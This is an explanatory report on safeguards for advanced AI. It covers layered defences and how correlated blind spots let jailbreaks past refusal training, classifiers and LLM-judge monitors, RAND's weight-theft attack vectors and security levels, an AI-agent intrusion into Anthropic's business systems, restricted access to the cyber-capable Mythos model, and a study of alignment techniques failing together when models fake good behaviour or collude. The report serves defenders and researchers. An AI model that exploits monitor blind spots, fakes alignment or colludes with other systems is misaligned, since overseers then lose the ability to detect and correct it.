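# Security, restricted access, robustness and competition as safeguards for advanced AI

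## The four safeguards and how layers add up

Safeguards for advanced AI are the measures that developers, governments and others use to keep powerful AI models from doing serious harm. A criminal group or foreign state can steal a model, and a customer can use one to plan an attack. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can take actions nobody authorized. If many hospitals or banks depend on one supplier, a fault at that supplier can stop them all at once. Whoever controls the strongest models may also gain more power than any company or government should have.

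Four kinds of safeguard address these dangers: security engineering, restricted access, robustness, and competition between suppliers. Each helps with some dangers but does little or nothing about others, which is reason enough to use several. Many developers also hope that if an attack gets past one safeguard, the next will stop it. How much protection this layering adds depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons, which makes a fiftyfold difference in a simple worked case.

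### Weights, jailbreaks and classifiers

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Learning them takes a vast amount of computing, but copying them takes only storage and a network connection, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Nobody can recall those copies, and a user can retrain one so that it stops refusing requests.

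Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most such requests, so a user who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

Because refusal training does not prevent all misuse, developers often add a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those linked to serious harm. Classifiers miss some dangerous exchanges and block some innocent ones, such as a virologist's. A stricter setting generally catches more of the dangerous exchanges but also blocks more of the innocent ones.

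### What each safeguard covers

Security engineering keeps outsiders and disloyal insiders away from the weights. It also provides containment, the technical limits on what an AI agent can reach while its developer trains, tests or uses it. It is therefore well suited to dealing with theft and with agents that exceed their authority. It does very little about paying customers with bad intentions, because they already have legitimate access. Guarding the weights also doesn't stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, because that requires only the outputs. Good security also leaves the model's owner in sole possession of it, so it doesn't address concerns about concentrated power.

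Restricted access means offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users through a service the developer controls. It reduces misuse by limiting how many people could attempt it and by tying each request to a known customer. It does not constrain a thief who has a copy of the weights, and it usually does not constrain the developer's own staff and agents, because the rules apply to customers. It also gives more power to whoever decides which users to approve.

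Robustness is how well a system, or the society around it, keeps working as intended under attack, error or surprise. For a model, this includes resisting jailbreaks and ignoring hostile instructions on a web page. For a society, it includes software patched against known holes, laboratories that check what they sell and to whom, and hospitals that can keep running when a computer system goes down. Society's defences matter a good deal because they still work after a model's weights have leaked. However, they do not prevent the leak or change who owns the strongest models.

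With competition between suppliers, several firms offer comparable models, so customers can switch when one fails, raises its prices or abuses its position. This reduces dependence on a shared supplier and spreads power. Competition does not protect against theft or misuse, and it probably makes both slightly worse, because more firms hold weights worth stealing and a user whom one firm turns away can try another.

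| Danger | Security engineering | Restricted access | Robustness | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Main safeguard | None | Limits the damage afterwards | None |
| Misuse by users | Little | Main safeguard | Main safeguard | None |
| Agents acting without authorization | Main safeguard, through containment | Little | Partial | None |
| Failure of a shared supplier | Partial | None | Partial | Main safeguard |
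| Concentrated power | None | None | None | Main safeguard |

These entries are judgements about how each safeguard works in principle, but they suggest that the four safeguards mainly address different dangers. Only misuse has two safeguards in the main role. Theft has one, backed up only by measures that limit the damage. For most of these dangers, then, layered protection has to come from within a single safeguard, such as a locked network with monitoring behind it and encrypted storage behind that.

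### Where the idea of layers comes from

Stacked protections are usually called defence in depth. The term began with French and German armies in the First World War, who used it for systems of connected trenches behind the front line, according to *Defense in Depth* by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers at the Second World War plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" device that would wreck the reactor to save the operators. By 1957 the language had reached official accident studies. According to one report, quoted in NRC (2016), even a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The phrase "defense in depth" appeared at Hanford around 1958 and in a letter to Congress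 about civilian reactors in 1965. People have used it loosely ever since, according to *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016).

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a more exact version with five levels: prevent abnormal operation, detect and control it, contain the accidents that designers foresaw, manage severe accidents, and protect the public off site. If one level fails, the next takes over. The group called the independence of the levels a key element and singled out fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that could impair several levels at once. It also laid down the rule that having several levels does not justify running the plant while one is missing.

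Most people now picture layered safeguards using the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, proposed in 1990. Each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's mistake. Others are latent failures, such as a poor design choice that goes unnoticed for months. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and the model emphasizes chance over deliberate action. This is a limitation for AI, because a thief or jailbreaker deliberately looks for a place where the holes already line up and can return to it once he has found it.

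Computer security took up defence in depth in the 2000s. The US Department of Defense defined it in a 2002 directive, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published its own version in 2006. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* and recommend the approach to AI developers. They take three principles from nuclear power: layers should be independent, they should differ in design, and there should be spares. Their example of layers that were not independent is the Fukushima Daiichi disaster, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries.

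In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single accident removed three of the four layers. The fourth kept the bomb from detonating.

Ee and colleagues doubt that AI developers can copy the nuclear model directly. Operators can put a reactor into a safe state by shutting it down. Reactors also come in a few well-studied designs, and engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail. AI software fails in more varied ways, and its designs change quickly. Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as a guide, partly because of these differences and partly because its defenders also face people who search for weak points. The general idea of defence in depth has still caught on. In *AI Alignment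 Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) cite both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as developers that appeal to it.

### The arithmetic

Layers can add protection by covering different points of entry, or by standing one behind another on the same path so that an attack has to beat all of them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, stresses the first approach, because a check on an agent's actions cannot fully undo the effect of poisoned data that reached the agent earlier. The multiplication of failure probabilities that makes defence in depth look so powerful applies only to layers on the same path.

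Take a harmful request that has to pass a model's refusal training, a classifier on the input and a classifier on the output. Say each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%, one attack in a thousand.

Now let a common cause defeat all three layers in 5% of attacks. It might be a disguise that appears in nobody's training data. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so a tester who examines the layers one at a time sees no difference. Of that 10%, 5 points come from the common cause. In the other 95% of attacks each layer therefore misses 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, and does so independently. The share that gets through is

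0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501,

which is about 5%, fifty times as many as before. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point for two barriers: when the independent failure rates are small, even a modest common cause can dominate the total.

Some obvious improvements therefore do almost nothing. Ten layers with the same blind spot would still let 5% of attacks through, and so would three that stopped every ordinary attack. But adding a fourth layer without the blind spot would cut the total to about 0.5%, even if that layer missed 10% of attacks itself.

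The example assumes that 50% of each layer's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three layers, which is high by the standards of industrial machinery. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where components share their design, surroundings or maintenance. With a beta factor of 10%, the three layers would let through about 1.1% of attacks, and with 1%, about 0.2%.

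There is less reason to expect such low figures for software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate programmers wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. A later repetition with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial overlap in their failures.

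*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured how well AI safeguards work together, using checks that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may go ahead. The test set held 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check, a list of fixed text rules, missed 13.4% of them. The others were language models acting as judges. The rules and a judge that missed 10.5% together let 1.3% through, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together let 5.2% through, compared with a predicted 1.1%. Each judge missed about half of the actions the other missed, which puts the pair near the harsh case above. Pairs of judges from different companies did no better.

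This is one preprint by one author, and those 560 actions all came from the project that built the rules. Yang also tried the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands from another team's collection. Each of them missed most of the commands, and the rules' misses were only about halfway to being independent of the judges'. The results are still a useful warning about how developers report their safeguards. Adding more rules to the list cut its own miss rate by a fifth, but the rules and three judges together caught nothing new. Even an independent layer adds little if it misses half of all cases, and the list missed 52.9% of a group of cases outside what its rules usually cover.

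No attacker adapted to the checks during Yang's test, and that probably matters more than the sample size. In the worked example, the common cause defeats the layers in 5% of attacks because 5% of attacks happen to exploit it. An attacker who learns of the weakness will use it every time, so the layers will give no protection against that attacker.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai asked whether alignment techniques, the methods developers use or propose to make a model's own behaviour safe, could fail for the same reasons. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. For each pairing, they drew on published work to argue whether the condition would threaten the technique.

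Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the better-rated ones. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has another model rate the outputs according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

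The other four are further from current practice or work differently:

- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined result.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that go with traits such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

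The three techniques closest to current practice share five of the seven failure modes. All three could fail if capabilities leap ahead or go far beyond the human level, or if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. All three rely on work being easier to judge than to do. None of them prevents emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. None can guarantee that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Of the other two failure modes, collusion between AI systems threatens the two techniques that rely on AI helpers or supervisors, and a cost too high for developers to accept threatens none of the three.

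Stacking these three methods therefore reduces risk much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Dung and Mai think research should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes in their grid but would cost the most. Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair because the only failure mode they share is poor generalisation from training, but nobody has yet shown that they can be made to work together.

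The study is based on reasoning, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. A mark in the grid means that a technique could fail under some condition. The grid does not show how likely the condition is, or how often two techniques would fail together when it holds, so nobody can turn five shared failure modes into a figure like the 5% above. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which its text describes as open to deception and collusion but its table marks as open to neither. The broad finding about the three familiar methods does not depend on that entry, and it seems plausible because all three apply the same kind of training to the same kind of model.

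Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, so their grid does not cover the four safeguards described here. The definitions of these safeguards are enough to identify one common cause of failure, which is theft of the model's weights. Restricted access and misuse classifiers both depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model, so a thief who copies the weights and runs them on his own machines escapes both.

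## Protecting model weights from theft

Stealing the weights defeats restricted access, misuse classifiers, limits on how many requests a customer may send, and the logs that staff search afterwards, because these are all on the developer's servers. Refusal training is copied with the weights, but a thief can train it away or try as many jailbreaks as they like with nobody watching. If the model later turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer cannot fix the stolen copy.

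Running a stolen model is also cheap compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and computers to run it. He may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time.

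Developers have other secrets, but RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read them directly. In a later report, RAND identified 44 ways to steal research ideas, which it called "algorithmic insights", and judged these ideas harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organization. A rival might still learn how to build the next model even if the weights were perfectly secure.

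### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could reach the weights or get closer to them, ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the building. They found evidence that most of these had been used in the real world. They included a method without such evidence if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several vouched that it had been used in attacks that stayed secret. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

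The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, each with all the abilities of the class below it. A security level is the protection a developer needs against the matching class:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3 should stop organized criminals and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
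- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

The experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection, where success means bringing the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The score also reflects whether such an attacker would accept the cost and the risk. RAND collected first estimates, showed the experts the combined results, and held workshops to debate them. It rejected any claim that a method was infeasible for a class known to have used it. The final scores are a judgement of where opinion centred, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

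In one example from a RAND press release, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80% chance. The lower figure describes one attempt, so the overall risk is higher when many groups try. If 20 groups try independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

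A defence is first needed at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack methods scored 1 for all three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states, so defences against those eight are needed only at SL4 and SL5.

The evidence is better for the lower half of the scale. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and what weaker attackers can do. They agreed much less about what states can do and about attacks that use physical access, suppliers or spies, where much of the evidence is secret. They agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. RAND warned that the scores described feasibility at the time and that some could change a lot. Attackers did not yet have today's AI agents, so the scores for the weaker classes are probably too low now.

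### What the controls stop

In 2024 RAND presented its levels as guidelines and said nobody should treat them as a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, is much closer to something an auditor could work through. It adapts 262 controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to defend against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and are designed so that a developer can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. There is some reason to doubt that timetable, because in 2024 RAND also thought most of its urgent recommendations would take about a year.

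The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights. An attacker who cannot break into the main store will look for a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, which is one of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list. Moving every copy onto a few monitored systems removes those targets, and giving fewer people and programs access leaves fewer accounts worth hijacking.

Developers can slow the theft of model weights by capping outgoing data, because the weights are so large. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need 23 days if the developer capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second. The cap need not hurt customers much, because text is so compact that the capped line could still carry about 250,000 tokens of answers every second. The cap only delays the thief, so it helps only if somebody is watching for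 unusual traffic. For the highest levels of security, RAND suggests building such limits into the physical connection, so that they stay in force even if an attacker takes over the software.

Two-person approval requires a colleague's consent before anyone can access the weights. This stops a lone insider or an outsider who has stolen one employee's credentials, but not two people working together or an attacker who breaks the approval system.

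Encryption protects weights in storage, but ordinarily a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing removes most of this exposure by using hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. Malicious software elsewhere on the machine, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, can then access only scrambled data. RAND found strong support for this in the industry but thought it would be harder to introduce than the other measures it considered urgent. An attacker who can open the hardware, or read secrets from its power use or stray signals, may still defeat the protection.

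Insider threat programmes guard against theft by people with authorised access. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired as an employee, none of which requires hacking. Vetting and monitoring make these methods harder, and they work best alongside two-person approval, because a spy who has passed vetting still needs a second person's approval.

The strongest protection against theft is to train and study a model on a network with no outside connection. An attacker must then get inside the building, recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before it arrives, and states have done all three. But a model on an isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to defend against the most capable attackers if a model interacts with the internet.

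Some of the controls in a list of 262 can fail together. Two-person approval, hardware login keys and staff permissions, for example, may all depend on one system for checking identities, and a flaw in that system could defeat all three. A physical cap on outgoing traffic would still work. For a developer that already has good access controls, a safeguard that doesn't depend on that system probably adds more security than another login check.

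### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged limits to its protection in a risk report published in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It expressly left out sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and said that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

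Anthropic's standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders, whom an earlier version of its safety policy defined as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These people are the best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

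The risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval, hardware login keys, separated networks and hourly renewal of the most powerful logins. rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, so outsiders can see what kinds of control exist but can't tell how well most of them work. Keeping weak points secret is sensible in security, but it means the public can't check the overall grade.

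Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, for three reasons. First, new computing sites run by different suppliers, some with weaker security than others, give attackers more places to try. Second, AI models improve attackers' abilities faster than defenders can improve their systems. Third, stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get at a model's abilities through ordinary access, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Restricting access therefore increases the need for strong security, and a developer that tightens only one of the two may shift the risk more than reduce it.

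Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from the end of August, is the company's own account of what it had done about this since April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The risk report came out after most of this work and still put states out of scope.

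On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. The assessments concern how well the companies would withstand an attack, and the Financial Times story does not allege that anyone has stolen a model.

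One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. She used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, which she put well below what is needed against a state like China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). In their reported replies, neither company disputed that rating. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task required continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI called the security of its models one of its main priorities and said that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI (Newsit, *OpenAI και Anthropic*).

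The claim that neither company can reliably stop a determined state is therefore well supported, at least for Anthropic, which says so itself. The exact grade is much less certain, because nobody has published the assessments and "at or just below" could mean a few missing controls or a serious gap. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may be vulnerable to theft by criminals as well as by states.

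The report came two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. A model that can help break encryption would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

### The October 2026 intrusion

Two months before the Financial Times report, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays researchers for finding weaknesses. Its staff tried to break in for several days and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

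The agents reached some sales, human resources and IT systems. They could see meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, along with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Inc. Russia, summarizing the Washington Post, adds that some Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. The agents did not reach the weights, the source code, customers' messages or the models' answers.

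Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day. It took the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. It also notified federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

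The two companies disagree about how serious this is. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. But Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He saw a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers and thought Anthropic could have done better.

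The result is mildly reassuring about the weights, but it is weak evidence. The intruders got into the business systems but did not get from there to the models, a step that separate networks are meant to prevent. The public accounts do not show how hard Cathedral tried to reach the weights, and Anthropic cut it off. A foreign agency would not report its findings and would work hard to avoid the monitoring, which caught only some of the activity even in this case.

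The intrusion also exposed information that weight security does not protect. Messages about advanced models may contain the kind of research ideas that RAND considers harder to protect than weights. Lists of salaries and job offers would help a spy decide whom to bribe or how to apply for a job. An unnamed senior US official argued that if a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That seems right for business systems. The older feasibility scores are also less trustworthy now, because the agents took half a day to complete an attack that skilled people had tried for several days without success.

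### Does stronger protection cost too much speed?

Moving beyond SL3 would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the models. Rosen accepts that this could slow development. Researchers would wait for approvals, work on isolated networks and lose some of their everyday tools. A developer that did this alone might also fall behind its rivals.

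The best evidence of how much effort stronger security takes is Anthropic's work in spring 2026, which occupied about 150 engineers and put most new product features on hold for a few months. Some researchers also stopped training new models for a while. That is a substantial burden, but a large company can bear it. However, the work achieved only a partial upgrade that fell short of SL4, and nobody has published comparable figures for reaching SL4 or SL5.

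Speed is also worth less if somebody can steal the result. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and there is a 20% chance that theft will wipe out the lead. The expected loss is 2.4 months. Protection that removed the risk would be worth a delay of up to 2.4 months, even to a developer that cared only about its lead. If it only halved the risk, it would be worth 1.2 months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the value of security in one respect, because a rival who steals one model does not acquire the staff and computers to build the next. More importantly, it understates that value by leaving out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, which the developer mostly does not bear.

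That omission is the strongest reason for governments to step in. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND thanked in 2024, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule for all domestic developers would also remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, though it would not bind foreign ones. To the objection that companies already have good reasons to protect themselves, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) replies that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months, so a government that waits for companies to act will be late. Arnold also argues that requiring developers to disclose their safety plans, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed, would not be enough.

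The argument about timing is convincing, but long lead times also limit what a law could achieve. A government can order companies to meet SL3 within a year or so, if RAND's estimate is roughly right, but it can't usefully order them to meet SL5 that quickly, because RAND thought in 2024 that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft list of 43 controls, has a target date of 2028 or 2029 and begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these need planning years ahead.

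This makes the case for public help stronger at the highest security levels than at the lowest. SL3 is close to good commercial practice, and companies of this size can pay for it themselves. RAND doubted that anyone would develop the hardware and isolated facilities for SL5 without being asked, so a government that wants them may have to commission them. Some of the most useful help would cost little. Rosen wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which they cannot buy.

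Government involvement would not guarantee success. RAND's examples of well-funded organizations that suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies. Enforcement also takes more than a written standard. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules and identified four elements that such enforcement regimes need, including leadership.

Tight security can also hinder outside scrutiny. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. Developers would have to vet each evaluator with such access and protect their account. The conflict is manageable where evaluators can test a model through an interface that does not let them copy it, but an evaluator who needs to examine the weights directly poses the same kind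 of security risk as any other insider.

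## Claude Mythos and access for vetted defenders

A developer that keeps its weights secure still has to decide who may use the model, and for what. Anthropic had to decide this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, and did not sell it to the public. OpenAI admitted thousands of people to a similar programme but reserved its most permissive models for a smaller group.

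### Why defenders go first

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. A programmer checking her own code and a criminal studying it might send a model identical requests, so a misuse classifier given only the request cannot distinguish between them. The developer can do better by checking who is asking and relaxing the model's refusals only for people with a legitimate reason. Policy researchers call this approach structured access, an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret.

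Restricted access also gives defenders a head start on fixing software flaws. Once attackers have a comparable model, they will find many of the same flaws, so defenders need to fix them before then. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards against misuse.

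The value of a head start depends heavily on how fast people can fix software. Suppose defenders find 4,000 serious flaws, can fix 200 a month, and have nine months before attackers catch up. They will fix 1,800 and leave 2,200 open. Finding another 4,000 flaws would not raise the number they fix, but doubling the speed of fixing would leave only 400 of the original flaws open. This invented example is optimistic, because users also have to install each update, and a published fix gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was.

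### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, test programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks.

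Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

The launch announcement did not describe how Anthropic would monitor its partners. For the current version, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers that were already exempt from data retention can remain exempt, which leaves Anthropic with less data to search if something goes wrong.

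In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

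Then in October, Anthropic largely replaced this selection of partners with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
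- Red Team Access covers authorized practice attacks and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must carry out background checks and show a record of security work.
- Specialized Access covers practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

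All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval normally covers only an organization's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model on clients' systems.

### What the UK tests found

The best public evidence that Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

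Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real attack needs many steps in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

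These networks were easier targets than most real ones. No defenders were watching them, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

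A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the AISI post quoted by Shah (2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025, AISI had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

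Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe, an argument that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out. The comparison weakens any claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it is poor evidence that such models are harmless, because OpenAI kept safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and restricted the version built for offensive testing. If the two models were that close, Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was much shorter than the six to 12 months it expected to have over the wider industry.

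### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, a total based on the partners' own counts. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 400 of them, and its staff judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

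Mozilla's result is more informative because it includes the repairs. Its programmers found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as they found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The figures for serious flaws, those of high or critical severity, shrink at nearly every stage:

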